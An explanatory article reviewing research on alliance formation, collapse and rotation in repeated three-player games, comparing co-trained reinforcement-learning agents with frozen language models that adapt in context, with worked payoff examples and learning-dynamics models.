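# In-context adaptation and co-training in repeated alliance games

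## What is an alliance game, and what are the two kinds of adaptation?

An alliance game has three or more players, two of whom can gain by working together against a third. The rules do not assign partners, and each partner can often earn more, at least for a round, by dropping the other. A well-known example is Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers fight over the continent around 1914. Researchers also study much smaller games, with only a few moves per player, because these leave a complete record of who helped whom.

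Artificial players can adapt to an alliance game in two ways. The first is co-training, in which several reinforcement-learning agents learn while playing one another. Each agent is usually a neural network whose numerical weights change after play, so that moves followed by high reward become more likely. The second is in-context adaptation, in which a large language model with fixed weights (a frozen model) changes its play only because the text it receives changes. In a repeated game, that text includes the record of earlier rounds. It is an open question whether in-context adaptation makes alliances form, collapse and rotate as co-training does. No known experiment tests both on the same alliance game, so any answer has to draw on separate studies of each.

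### Repeated games and social dilemmas

*Decision-Making in Repeated Games* defines a repeated game as a single "stage game" played repeatedly under the same rules, with each round's moves visible to the players afterwards. Seeing those moves lets players reward or punish each other for what they did earlier.

Game theorists usually start by looking for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player could earn more by changing only its own. An equilibrium can still be bad for every player. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both earn R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns T (temptation) and the cooperator earns S (the sucker's payoff). Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, set T =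 4, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −2. Defecting then earns 4 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −2 against a defector, so each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Both therefore end up with 0, when they could have had 2 by cooperating.

The prisoner's dilemma belongs to a wider family. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, call a two-player game a social dilemma if it meets three conditions:

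- R > P, so both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- R > S, so cooperating together beats cooperating alone.
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

"Greed" and "fear" are labels for differences between payoffs. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses them the same way and explicitly sets aside any emotion the words suggest. The prisoner's dilemma has both. Chicken has only greed, and Stag Hunt, where the danger is cooperating alone, has only fear. Hughes and colleagues add an optional fourth condition, 2R > T + S, which makes the dilemma "strict". Under this condition, two players do better by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other.

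Repeating a game can make cooperation an equilibrium if the players don't know which round is the last and care enough about later rounds. Two strategies that can sustain cooperation are tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move, and grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects once, then defects forever. If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the start. Announcing the number of rounds in an experiment therefore favors defection.

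### Adding a third player

When two players compete for a fixed prize, each can secure a certain average payoff without adapting, because the minimax theorem guarantees a strategy that achieves it whatever the opponent does. Hughes and colleagues point out that the theorem has no general counterpart for three or more players. How much a player can earn then depends on what the others do and whether one of them will cooperate.

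Hughes and colleagues build on this to define an alliance dilemma in games where any gain for one player is a loss for the rest. If every player but two has a fixed policy, the remaining pair faces an ordinary two-player game. A policy is the rule, possibly with some randomness, that turns what a player has seen into its next action. The pair is in an alliance dilemma if their two-player game is a social dilemma. In a three-player game, only one player's policy has to be fixed, and Hughes and colleagues call that player "stubborn".

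Such situations are common, at least among very simple games. Hughes and colleagues sampled 1,000 symmetric three-player games with two actions each and tried 11 policies for the stubborn player, from always choosing one action to always choosing the other. In 54% of the games, at least one of these policies left the other two players in a social dilemma, and 12% of those dilemmas were strict. Dilemmas were more frequent when the stubborn player was more predictable. The definition applies to one policy of the third player at a time, so if that player is also learning, the dilemma facing the other two can appear, change or vanish as its policy changes.

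### A worked example: Odd One Out

In Odd One Out, three players each choose one of two actions. A player whose choice differs from the other two wins the whole prize, worth 1. If all three choose alike they split it. Suppose player C never changes its action. Players A and B can then each match C or differ from C, with these results:

| A | B | A earns | B earns | C earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
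| matches C | matches C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| matches C | differs | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| differs | matches C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| differs | differs | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Matching is the cooperative move here, which gives R = 1/3, T = 1, S = 0 and P = 0. Both matching beats both differing, and it beats matching alone, so the first two conditions hold. The temptation is large: a player whose partner matches can triple its payoff by differing. Fear is absent, because a player whose partner differs gets nothing either way. The dilemma is therefore of the greed type. It is also non-strict, since 2R is 2/3 and T + S is 1. (Hughes and colleagues label the game inconsistently, with one parameter at 0 in the main text and at 1 in the appendix. The rule in words agrees with the appendix and with their payoff table.)

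Non-strictness has a practical consequence. If A and B both match every time, C still gets a third of the prize. If they take turns, with one matching while the other differs, each averages 1/2 and C gets nothing. Hughes and colleagues calculate that if A and B use identical random policies, they do best by matching C three-quarters of the time, which gives each an average of 3/8. Taking turns earns more, but the pair must know whose turn it is, from memory or by agreement. Once they do, neither gains by deviating in a given round, because the player due to win already gets the whole prize and the player due to lose would get nothing either way. Settling into turns is hard, though, and two learners in Hughes and colleagues' simulations instead drifted toward both differing, which gives C the prize.

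A companion game, Matching, illustrates fear. The odd player out loses and the other two split the prize. Against a stubborn C, A and B earn 1/2 each if both oppose C and 1/3 each if both join it. If only A joins C, A still earns 1/2 and B earns 0. A gains nothing by betraying B, so greed is absent, but B has good reason to worry about being left to oppose C alone.

### Changing the weights and changing the context

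Co-training runs over many episodes, each a complete play of the game. The agents choose actions and collect rewards, then a training algorithm slightly adjusts each agent's weights to make actions that did better than expected more probable. In naive multi-agent reinforcement learning, each agent maximises its own reward and treats the other learners as part of its environment, even though their behaviour changes as they learn. Training can take millions of episodes. In a simulated survival game that Baker used, 1,000 training iterations corresponded to roughly 3.8 million episodes.

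A frozen model's weights do not change during an experiment. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) turned the payoff table into a short written description, sent it to the model and asked for a single-token answer naming its choice. After each round, they added both players' choices and scores to the text and sent it to the model again. Over the 10 rounds, the model could learn about its opponent only from this text.

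In one test, GPT-4, now an old model, played against a scripted partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. When the researchers told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it resumed cooperating in round 3, though its weights were the same. Permanent defection may have been sensible because the number of rounds was known, so the test shows GPT-4's sensitivity to the text more clearly than it shows bad judgement.

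Newer experiments keep this basic design and vary what the model sees. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) runs games of 100 rounds, against either the same opponent throughout or a changing one. *The Memory Curse* (2026) shows the model only a set number of recent rounds and tells it that another round will follow with 99% probability, so the model doesn't know which round will be the last. These games have only two players, so there is no outsider to ally against. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes research on groups of language-model agents as conspicuously missing, and argues that such groups raise problems of membership and stability that two-player games do not.

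A player can change its actions without changing its policy. A tit-for-tat player, for example, may cooperate, defect and cooperate again within one game while following the same policy throughout. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) treats a policy as depending on the history so far and the weights. In-context adaptation changes the history but not the weights. Training changes the weights, so the same history can lead to a different action. If an agent is shown the same history at two different times and its action probabilities differ, its policy has changed. By this test, GPT-4 changed its actions but not its policy when it turned to permanent defection, and that policy looked much like grim trigger.

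The two kinds of adaptation can also occur in the same agent. The agents of Weis and colleagues adjust to an opponent within an episode by using its history, and their weights also change across episodes. The agents that Hughes and colleagues trained on larger games had a memory component too. A fair comparison therefore has to separate changes within an episode from changes across episodes. An alliance that collapses in round 40 of a game is different from an alliance that stops forming after a million games of training, even if the two graphs look alike.

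### Counting emergence, collapse and cycling

An alliance emerges when two players come to support each other although no rule or instruction has paired them. To count alliances, an observer needs to know who supports whom in each round. This is hard to tell in Odd One Out, because a player who matches C might be helping a partner or just guessing. Prisoner's Buddy, a game Baker designed, makes support explicit by having each player name another player or sit out. Two players who name each other earn 2 each. If a player names someone who doesn't name them back, the first player loses 2 and the named player gains 1. A player can also gain by betraying a partner. If Alice leaves Bob for Eve, and Eve names her back while Bob still names her, Alice earns 3 that round instead of 2.

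Baker counted how many agents were on a team at each step, and for how many consecutive steps two agents kept choosing each other. The duration matters more than the count because pairs formed by chance rarely last. If five players each named one of the other four at random, about 0.6 mutual pairs would form per round, but any given pair would have only a 1 in 16 chance of repeating in the next round. For the survival game, where nobody names a partner, Baker used the share of deaths that fell on a single agent. With three agents, an even split is one third, and a much larger share suggests that two are ganging up on the other. The share of deaths is weaker evidence, since an agent might also die often because it plays badly.

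Diplomacy is an intermediate case, because players can order their units to support another player's attack or defence. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015), a study of 249 online games between people, counted a friendship as stable if it included at least two consecutive, reciprocated acts of support and spanned at least three seasons of game time, with no more than five seasons between acts. A stable friendship ended in betrayal if at least two hostile acts followed, and the betrayer was the player who committed the first one.

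An alliance collapses when mutual support ends and does not return, which is a slightly stricter condition than betrayal. A pause near the end of a game looks the same as a collapse, because the record stops before support can resume. Breakups are also common among people, so an artificial player is not unusual just because its alliances sometimes break. Niculae and colleagues put the chance that a friendship ends at 35% when it has lasted two seasons and at 23% after ten or more. They also found that friends became enemies about five times as often as enemies became friends.

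Cycling requires an order as well as change. Three players can form three pairs, AB, BC and CA. If the alliance moves from AB to BC to CA and back to AB, it has gone once around the circle, and any change of pair is a step either forward or backward. An index from research on rock-paper-scissors then applies directly:

(forward steps − backward steps) / (forward steps + backward steps)

A value near 1 or −1 means steady rotation in one direction, and a value near 0 means partners change in no consistent order. The index comes from *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013), which reports distinct cycles in groups of eight people. The result can depend on the counting rule, since *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) corrects two mathematical mistakes in the original counting routine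 and reports significant cycles where the first paper had found weak ones or none.

Detecting slow cycles also requires long records. Xu and Wang (2012), in *Do cycles dissipate when subjects must choose simultaneously?*, applied the index, from an earlier draft, to 12 groups of six students who played rock-paper-scissors for 300 rounds. The mix of choices in a group crossed the counting line about 29 times in one direction and 20 in the other, for an average index of 0.17. This imbalance became statistically detectable only after roughly 100 to 150 rounds. The 10-round games that Akata and colleagues used allow at most nine changes of partner, which might reveal a perfect rotation but not a drift as slight as the students'.

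## Do reinforcement-learning agents that train together form alliances?

In most published experiments, ordinary reinforcement learners that train together don't form alliances, even when two would clearly gain by it. Alliances have appeared when researchers changed the training so that a learner could rely on a partner's support or had a stake in the partner's reward. Most of this evidence comes from two 2020 papers, by Hughes and colleagues and by Baker. Both used small networks and simple games, so their findings are early. The alliance dilemma they studied was present in over half of the random games that Hughes and colleagues sampled.

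### Why simple learners fail to ally

In Odd One Out, where the odd player out takes the whole prize, suppose again that player C never changes its action and that player B matches C with probability x. If B differs from C, A gets nothing whatever it does. If B matches C, A gets a third of the prize by matching too and the whole prize by differing. A's average share is therefore x/3 for matching and x for differing, which is three times as much for any x above zero. An algorithm that makes higher-reward actions more likely will make A match less often. B is in the same position, so it will match less often too.

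This pulls the pair away from its best joint policy. If each matches with probability p, they earn 2/3 between them when both match and 1 when only one does, so their combined average is (2/3)p² + 2p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 3/4, where each earns 3/8. But when B matches three-quarters of the time, A earns 3/4 on average by always differing and only 1/4 by always matching. Two learners that started at the best joint policy would therefore begin to match less, and C would win more often.

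Each learner counts only its own reward, so when A matches C and gives B a chance to win, B's benefit does nothing to reinforce A's choice. Each policy in this calculation is also a single probability, with no memory of earlier rounds, so B cannot repay A later.

Hughes and colleagues simulated the learning process and found that its path also depended heavily on where the two learners started and how fast each one learned. A likely reason is that A's advantage from differing, 2x/3, shrinks as B matches less. If B stops matching entirely, A earns nothing from either action and has no reason to change. A small head start for one learner can therefore change where both end up.

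Letting C learn as well doesn't help. Hughes and colleagues show that two of the three players then converge on opposite actions, after which the third gets nothing whichever action it picks and only decides which of the others wins. The two players who end up on the same action would both earn more by taking turns against the winner, but they don't learn to do so.

In Matching, the companion game, the alliance fails because of fear instead of greed. A and B do best if both oppose C. If B opposes C with probability y, A earns y/2 on average by opposing C and y/2 + (1 − y)/3 by joining it, so joining is better unless B is certain to oppose C. In the simulations, both learners ended up joining C, earning 1/3 each, from every starting point except the best joint policy. Strictness seems to matter little for this kind of failure, since it occurs both in Matching, which is a strict dilemma, and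 in Odd One Out, which is not.

*Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, in a three-player majority vote. A player gets 1/2 for being in the majority, −1 for being in the minority and 0 if everyone agrees, which are the payoffs of Matching on a different scale. An agent that trains by self-play can settle on either action. If it then meets two opponents who always choose the other one, it loses every round. Their shared habit has the effect of an alliance, even if they never coordinated. The agent can secure an equal share only by observing them and adapting.

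### Gifting

Memory might help agents form alliances, because it lets them repay each other. Hughes and colleagues gave their learners a memory component and trained them on a longer game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player must either give one of these chips to another player or discard it. After 15 turns, no player has any chips of its own colour left, and the player with the most chips wins a prize of 1. Players who tie for first share the prize.

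If everyone discards, all three finish with no chips and get 1/3 each. Two players who exchange chips finish ahead of the third and get 1/2 each. But if A and B have exchanged four chips each and A then gives B its fifth and last, B can discard its own last chip, finish with five chips to A's four, and win the whole prize. A can foresee this and so has reason to withhold its last chip, and the same reasoning extends back to the first turn. Always discarding is therefore an equilibrium at every stage of the game.

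The independent learners quickly reached that equilibrium. They began with different rates of discarding because their networks started from random weights, but gifts fell to zero and the games ended in three-way draws. Hughes and colleagues report averages over 10 training runs.

They then replaced one learner with a scripted bot that copied another learner's behaviour, returning a chip whenever that learner gave it one. That learner now learned to give chips, and the two reached a two-way draw, while the third player got nothing. So the network and the algorithm could both support an alliance, but the independent learners lacked a partner who already reciprocated. A learner gains nothing from giving until others repay gifts, and the others have no reason to learn to repay until somebody gives.

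The bot also makes the learner's problem much easier, since it never betrays and follows a fixed rule. The experiment shows that a learner can adapt to a loyal partner, but not that two learners can become loyal to each other.

### Contracts between learners

Hughes and colleagues next let the learners make contracts. At every step, each player could offer a contract naming a partner, an action for the partner to take and an action the player would take in return. If two players offered the same contract, the game enforced it by blocking all their other actions. The players saw the previous step's offers. They received no reward for signing, and learned both how to play and what to offer from the ordinary Gifting reward.

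In one experiment, two learners could sign contracts and the third could not. The two consistently reached a two-way draw and left the third with nothing. They had formed an alliance at the third's expense, but the design determined who could ally with whom. When all three could sign, any pair could ally, and rewards became unstable during training as the players competed for contracts. In 50 games played after training, players who signed more gifting contracts also collected more chips, which is expected because an enforced gifting contract delivers a chip.

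Enforcing promises removes the temptation to break them, which was much of the original dilemma. Hughes and colleagues therefore tried a weaker form of enforcement, in which a player who signed had six steps to carry out its promise and lost 1 if it failed. This penalty is larger than the 1/2 a player could gain by turning a two-way draw into an outright win, so betrayal left the player worse off.

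The learners still had trouble getting started. Early in training they acted almost at random and broke most of the contracts they signed. The easiest way to avoid penalties was to stop signing, and once they had learned to refuse, they could not discover that contracts could be useful. Hughes and colleagues solved this by forcing offers. At each step, if two players were free to sign, the game picked a random contract between them and made each propose it with probability at least 0.5. The researchers switched this off in evaluation games.

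With forced offers during training, the players first signed contracts to discard, which kept them in three-way draws. Later they discovered gifting contracts and began to form pairs in which each member earned 1/2 and the third player earned 0. They gifted less than players under binding contracts, probably because players still broke some promises. These alliances count as emergent because no rule determined the pairs, but they depended on a system of penalties and on a training aid that made the players keep trying contracts.

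Such contracts are also awkward in larger games. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) discusses Cleanup, a game in which somebody has to remove waste before the group can benefit. For a contract about single actions, a designer would have to spell out "clean the waste" as a sequence of moves, and no player would agree to be bound to it. In the paper's approach, players instead agree to transfer reward according to what each one does. In its prisoner's dilemma example, a player who defects transfers 1.5 units of reward to the other, and any player can veto the contract. These contracts make it easier for a whole group to cooperate, but they aren't aimed at an outsider.

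In principle, players can also sustain an alliance without an outside authority. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Three-Gambler Ruin Game* (2024) considers three players who try to bankrupt one another. Two of them could agree to play only against the third, and each could threaten to turn on the other permanently after a betrayal. The paper offers this as an initial idea and doesn't prove that it is an equilibrium. Even if this works, the partners must first arrive at these strategies, and independent learners get stuck at that step.

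### Sharing rewards during training

Baker found a way to produce reciprocal strategies without contracts. The method, randomized uncertain social preferences, changes the players' rewards during training but not the game's moves or rules. At the start of each training episode, it randomly divides the players into groups, some of which may contain only one player. Each player's training reward becomes a weighted average of its own reward and those of the other members of its group, with new weights drawn for every episode.

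Giving an agent a share of its partner's reward during training can remove its incentive to betray that partner. In Prisoner's Buddy, a selfish Alice gains by leaving Bob for Eve, because she earns 3 that round instead of 2, while Bob loses 2. Suppose that Alice's training reward instead gives a weight of 0.6 to her own result and 0.4 to Bob's. Staying with Bob is worth 2, because both earn 2, while betraying him is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1. Staying gives her the higher reward as long as the weight on her own result is below 0.8, with the rest on Bob's.

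Each player sees a noisy version of these weights and is told how noisy it is, and the noise level differs between players. A player who can't tell whether another shares its interests has to judge by the other's actions, which encourages it to help those who help and resist those who don't. Baker suggests that selfish learners rarely face this pressure in self-play, because they all converge on defection and never meet varied opponents. For the tests, Baker removed the sharing and the noise, so every player earned only its own reward and knew that this was the case.

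In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, selfish agents learned to always defect. Agents trained with shared rewards cooperated with each other, and they defected more often against a partner who always defected than against one who always cooperated. When all players saw the same noisy reading of the reward-sharing weights, reciprocity never appeared and the agents again always defected. When each player got a separate reading with the same level of noise, the agents cooperated, though they often kept cooperating with a partner who always defected.

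Training with old versions of the agents was also important. In most of these experiments, each player had a 10% chance of being replaced during training by an earlier version, so the current agents met a wider range of behaviour. Baker found this crucial for stable reciprocity. It also mattered in a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which two players at a time played while the third watched. The trained agents learned to treat a player they had only watched according to how it had treated others. They could also learn to favour a previous cooperative partner over a player who always defected, by up to 60% in some runs, but only if training included a high share of old versions. Keeping track of who has helped whom is useful in any alliance with more than one possible partner.

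### Prisoner's Buddy and Oasis

Baker tested whether the method also led to lasting pairs, using Prisoner's Buddy with five players. A player who sits out gets 0, a player whose choice is returned gets 2, and a player whose choice is not returned loses 2. Choosing someone therefore has a positive expected reward only if the chance of being chosen back is above one half. If all five players choose another player at random, that chance is 1 in 4, and the expected reward from a choice is −1. Selfish learners formed no teams and averaged a reward of 0.

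The agents trained with shared rewards formed teams, and pairs formed early in an episode often lasted almost to its end. Between scored rounds, the players had four steps in which they could name one another without any payoff, which let them work out who would pair with whom. Dividing players into separate groups during training made the pairs more stable than sharing rewards among all players did.

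Since five players can form at most two pairs, someone is always left out. But a pair's reward isn't taken from the fifth player, so Prisoner's Buddy is a better test of loyalty than of ganging up.

Oasis, the simulated survival game, has more direct conflict. Each of the three players loses one unit of health per step, regains health by eating, and can attack the others. The only food source supplies 2.1 to 2.7 units per step, enough for two players but not three. A player earns a reward of 1 for each step it stays alive and loses 100 when it dies. It then waits 100 steps at the edge of the area and returns with full health. Two players can keep the third away from the food, but each may be tempted to switch sides if a fight leaves its partner weak.

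Selfish learners died often, with deaths spread fairly evenly among the three players. Agents trained with shared rewards and enough uncertainty died less often, and one player suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. Baker interprets this as two players forming a coalition that mostly excluded the third. This is plausible because the agents were trained by self-play and so are unlikely to differ much in skill, but the evidence is indirect. An agent that dies early returns late to a food source that the others already hold, so some of the imbalance could persist even if the other two don't actively support each other.

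The alliances in Oasis were also imperfect. When Baker trained a fixed team of two against one, the pair controlled the food consistently and earned more than agents that had to find their own partners. Learning was slow, taking millions of episodes, and the experiment used 8 graphics processors and 2,000 ordinary processors for about half a day. Old versions of the agents were important in the prisoner's dilemma, but Baker used none in Oasis, so they can't explain the result there.

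### Newer research

No known study from 2025 or 2026 tests whether independent learners ally against an outsider while training together. The closest recent work examines how learners choose partners in two-player dilemmas. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 agents, each with its own neural networks, to play the prisoner's dilemma. When opponents were assigned randomly, most runs on densely connected networks of players ended in complete mutual defection. Letting agents choose their partners encouraged cooperation.

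Telling agents whom they were playing could undo this benefit. When agents saw an opponent's identity and only its most recent action, mutual cooperation fell below 30% of interactions. When they saw the last 5 or 10 actions, it rose above 50% and no longer differed clearly from the results without identities. Alliances need some way to recognise a partner, but Son and colleagues explain that identities also allowed defectors to seek out unconditional cooperators and avoid players who retaliated.

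*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) analyses a similar situation mathematically. In its model, learners who always keep their partner or always switch end up defecting. Cooperation can grow under a rule called out-for-tat, in which two players stay together only if both cooperated. In two-round episodes, it grows if b × V > 2c, where b is what a player gains from a cooperating partner, c is what it gains by defecting and V is the variance in players' probabilities of cooperating. The variance of a set of probabilities can't exceed 1/4, so b must be more than eight times c in this case (the paper states a looser bound of four times). Longer episodes relax the requirement.

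If everyone cooperates at the same rate, V is zero and all partners are equally good, so choosing a partner achieves nothing. This fits Baker's finding that learners need to meet varied opponents. But Russell and colleagues impose the rule for keeping partners, and their players don't compete with an outsider.

An earlier paper, *Leading the Pack* (2023), comes closer to showing an alliance. It trains agents called shapers over long stretches in which their co-players are also learning, so that shapers can learn to influence what the others learn. In a game called Snowdrift, where only one player has to do the work, having more shapers helped them coordinate on which naive learner to exploit. This only suggests that the shapers ganged up, because the paper measured the group's total welfare and not who supported whom. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, welfare was highest when about a third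 of the players were shapers and fell when there were too many.

The choice of learning algorithm may matter too. In earlier market simulations, sellers using Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action, could learn to collude by keeping prices high at their customers' expense. Nisan and Zerah (2026) prove in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* that a broad class of other learning algorithms cannot collude in such markets. The parallel with alliance games is loose because customers aren't players in these markets, but the difference between algorithms is still a reason not to assume that the failures in Gifting extend to every algorithm.

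Two other studies have titles that suggest alliances, but neither settles the question. In *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, Sharan and Adak (2024) trained agents on a four-player game designed around coalitions and betrayal. But they removed negotiation, trained all four players through one shared network, rewarded legal, quick play, and did not measure alliances. In *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the coalitions are subgroups of a single team fighting a common enemy, so members have no rival in the game to side with against each other.

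### Conditions that produced alliances

The results from 2020 sort by what made a partner's support worthwhile during training:

| Training condition | Game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish rewards, no added mechanism | Gifting, Prisoner's Buddy, Oasis | No alliance |
| A bot copies the learner's gifts | Gifting | Learner and bot share the prize |
| Two of three players can sign binding contracts | Gifting | Those two share the prize |
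| Penalties for broken contracts, with forced offers | Gifting | Pairs form late in training |
| Random, uncertain reward sharing | Prisoner's Buddy | Lasting pairs |
| Random, uncertain reward sharing | Oasis | Up to 90% of deaths fall on one player |

The conditions differ in how much they do to create an alliance. A copying bot is already a loyal partner, and binding contracts make betrayal impossible for as long as they apply. Baker's method does less because it is not used when the agents play the final game. Its agents must work out whom to support during each episode, using only their memory of that episode. Their weights stay fixed, so they form pairs by adapting within the episode, an ability they learned over millions of training episodes. A frozen language model would need to have acquired a comparable ability before the game began.

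## Why do alliances under joint training break and rotate?

An alliance between learners can break because the payoffs always allow an outsider to offer one partner a better deal. It can also break because learning itself can cycle, since each agent is adjusting to others who are adjusting too. Simple models of both mechanisms produce cycles. Theory therefore suggests that alliances among co-trained agents will rotate, but none of the closest experiments recorded pairs replacing one another in a recurring order. They found unstable rewards, passing phases or partners that settled down.

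### Dividing one unit by majority

Suppose players A, B and C must divide one unit of money, and any two of them can impose a division. A pair can therefore take everything and leave the third player with nothing. Game theorists would ask whether this game has a core, meaning a set of divisions that no group could improve on for all its members by breaking away. The lecture notes *Cooperative Game Theory* prove that it doesn't. If the shares are a, b and c, a division is safe from every pair only if

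a + b ≥ 1, a + c ≥ 1 and b + c ≥ 1.

Adding these together gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 3, so the shares would have to total at least 1.5, but there is only 1 to divide. According to the notes, a game in which a coalition wins either everything or nothing has a core only if some player belongs to every winning coalition. If every winning pair had to include A, for example, B and C could not threaten to form a winning pair without A, and the only stable division would give A the whole unit. In the majority game no player has such a veto, so every partner is replaceable.

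The player who is left out can use this to break up any pair:

| Current pair | A | B | C | Offer that breaks the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | C offers B 0.6 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | A offers C 0.6 |
| C and A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | B offers A 0.6 |

When A accepts the last offer, the division is back where it started. The excluded player always bids for the ally with the smaller share, because a lower offer is enough to win that player over. At the start, C has to offer B more than 0.4 but would have to offer A more than 0.6. The pairs form in a fixed order, so the index of forward and backward steps would be 1.

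An empty core doesn't guarantee this order. C needs to offer B only slightly more than 0.4, say 0.41, and can keep 0.59. A is now left out and B still has the smaller share, so A offers B 0.42. If each bid rises by 0.01, B alternates between A and C until its share reaches a half. Every forward step is followed by a backward one, so the index stays at about 0. The same instability can produce either rotation or simple switching, depending on how much the players raise their bids.

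*Effective Coalitions and the Core*, a set of teaching notes, describes a similar game in which two players can carry off a piece of treasure. The notes predict that negotiations among three players will go "around and around inconclusively". They predict that four players will form two pairs and that each pair will split its treasure equally, which leaves nobody to make a rival offer.

The prediction of endless bargaining assumes that players accept any offer that beats what they have now. Over one full cycle above, each player gets 0.6, 0.4 and 0, an average of 1/3. Two players who split the unit equally and ignored every offer would average 1/2 each. A player who looks further ahead has a reason to stay in the alliance if it expects its partner to stay too.

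People often don't follow the simple prediction either. *Equitable Distribution in a Three Players Problem* (Szopa, 2014) reports an experiment in which agreements among all three players were the most probable result, even though the core was empty. In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025), people bargained by majority rule in games of one, two or three rounds. In theory, the first proposer should offer a share to one weak partner in exchange for support. In longer games, the first proposer got a smaller share and the outcomes were closer to equal division.

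A rule that makes the first agreement final can also stop the outbidding. *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyses a game in which the proposer chooses the winning coalition whose members require the smallest total share. The game ends when those members accept, and everyone outside gets nothing. If several coalitions tie, the analysis assumes the proposer picks one at random, so partners could change from one game to the next without following any order. *Fair collaborative vehicle routing* (2023) trained three agents to bargain over the gains from pooling delivery routes. The first accepted proposal ended the game, so no partner could be lured away afterwards. After 10,000 epochs, the agents had learned to agree in the first step and share the gains equally.

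### Learners that chase one another

Learners can also cycle through policies without making any offers. In co-training, each agent moves towards a best response to the others' current policies, but those policies are also changing. A simple example is Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ.

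Let x be the probability that the first player chooses heads, and y the probability that the second does. Under the replicator equation, the probability of an action grows at a rate proportional to the difference between what it earns and what the player earns on average. In Matching Pennies this gives

dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = 2y(1 − y)(1 − 2x).

The first player wins by matching, so it shifts towards heads whenever y is above 1/2, while the second wins by differing and shifts towards tails whenever x is above 1/2. Suppose they start at x = 0.8 and y = 0.5. The second player moves towards tails and the first follows, which takes them to x = 0.5 and y = 0.2. The first player keeps moving towards tails while the second turns back towards heads, until x = 0.2 and y = 0.5. The first then follows the second towards heads, and they return to the start by way of x = 0.5 and y = 0.8.

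This loop never converges to the equilibrium, where both players choose heads half the time, because the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant as the players learn. Its logarithm changes at the rate 2(1 − 2x)(2y − 1) + 2(1 − 2y)(1 − 2x), and these two terms cancel. The product is 1/16 (0.0625) at the equilibrium, but the players in the example begin at 0.04, so they never reach it. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) describes a conserved quantity of this kind as the players' total distance from equilibrium and compares it to the energy of a physical system.

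*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves a much more general result. It covers a family of algorithms, including the replicator equation, that favour the actions with the highest total payoff so far, with a penalty that discourages players from committing to one action too early. In two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, almost every learning path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even if the players use different penalties. But if the game's only equilibrium has each player using a single action, learning converges to it.

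The proof treats learning as a continuous process, but real training moves in discrete steps. More seriously, the theorem covers more than two players only if each player's payoff is the sum of separate two-player contests, each with a constant total. Alliance games generally don't have this form. In Odd One Out, for example, A's payoff depends on what B and C do together.

Several forces can also act on three learners at once. In *Nash Equilibrium and Learning Dynamics in Three-Player Matching m-Action Games*, Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2024) analyse a game in which three players try to match one another's actions. They find one force that makes the players synchronise, another that makes them switch actions in rotation, and a third that makes them seek competition. Learning can therefore push three players to rotate, though in this game they rotate their actions rather than their alliances.

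### From defection to reciprocity and back

In the replicator equation, which biologists use to model populations, strategies that earn more become more common. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied a population playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma with three strategies: always defect, always cooperate and tit-for-tat. The population moved from defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation, and back to defection.

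The payoffs that Baker used show why. Over a game of 10 rounds, each strategy in the left-hand column would earn the following totals:

| | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat | Against always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 4 | 40 |
| Tit-for-tat | −2 | 20 | 20 |
| Always cooperate | −20 | 20 | 20 |

A single tit-for-tat player among defectors earns slightly less than the defectors do. But once tit-for-tat players exceed 1/9 of the population, the 20 points they earn from one another outweigh their losses. In a small population, they can reach that share by chance. When the defectors are gone, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation earn the same, so unconditional cooperators can become more common by chance. If they exceed 4/9 of the population, a new defector earns more than anyone else, and defection can spread again.

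Chance matters in this cycle because always defecting is the game's only strict equilibrium, meaning that any other strategy does worse against a population of defectors. Imhof and colleagues found that the population cycled anyway, and that it could spend nearly all its time at tit-for-tat. A population may therefore cooperate most of the time and still be unstable.

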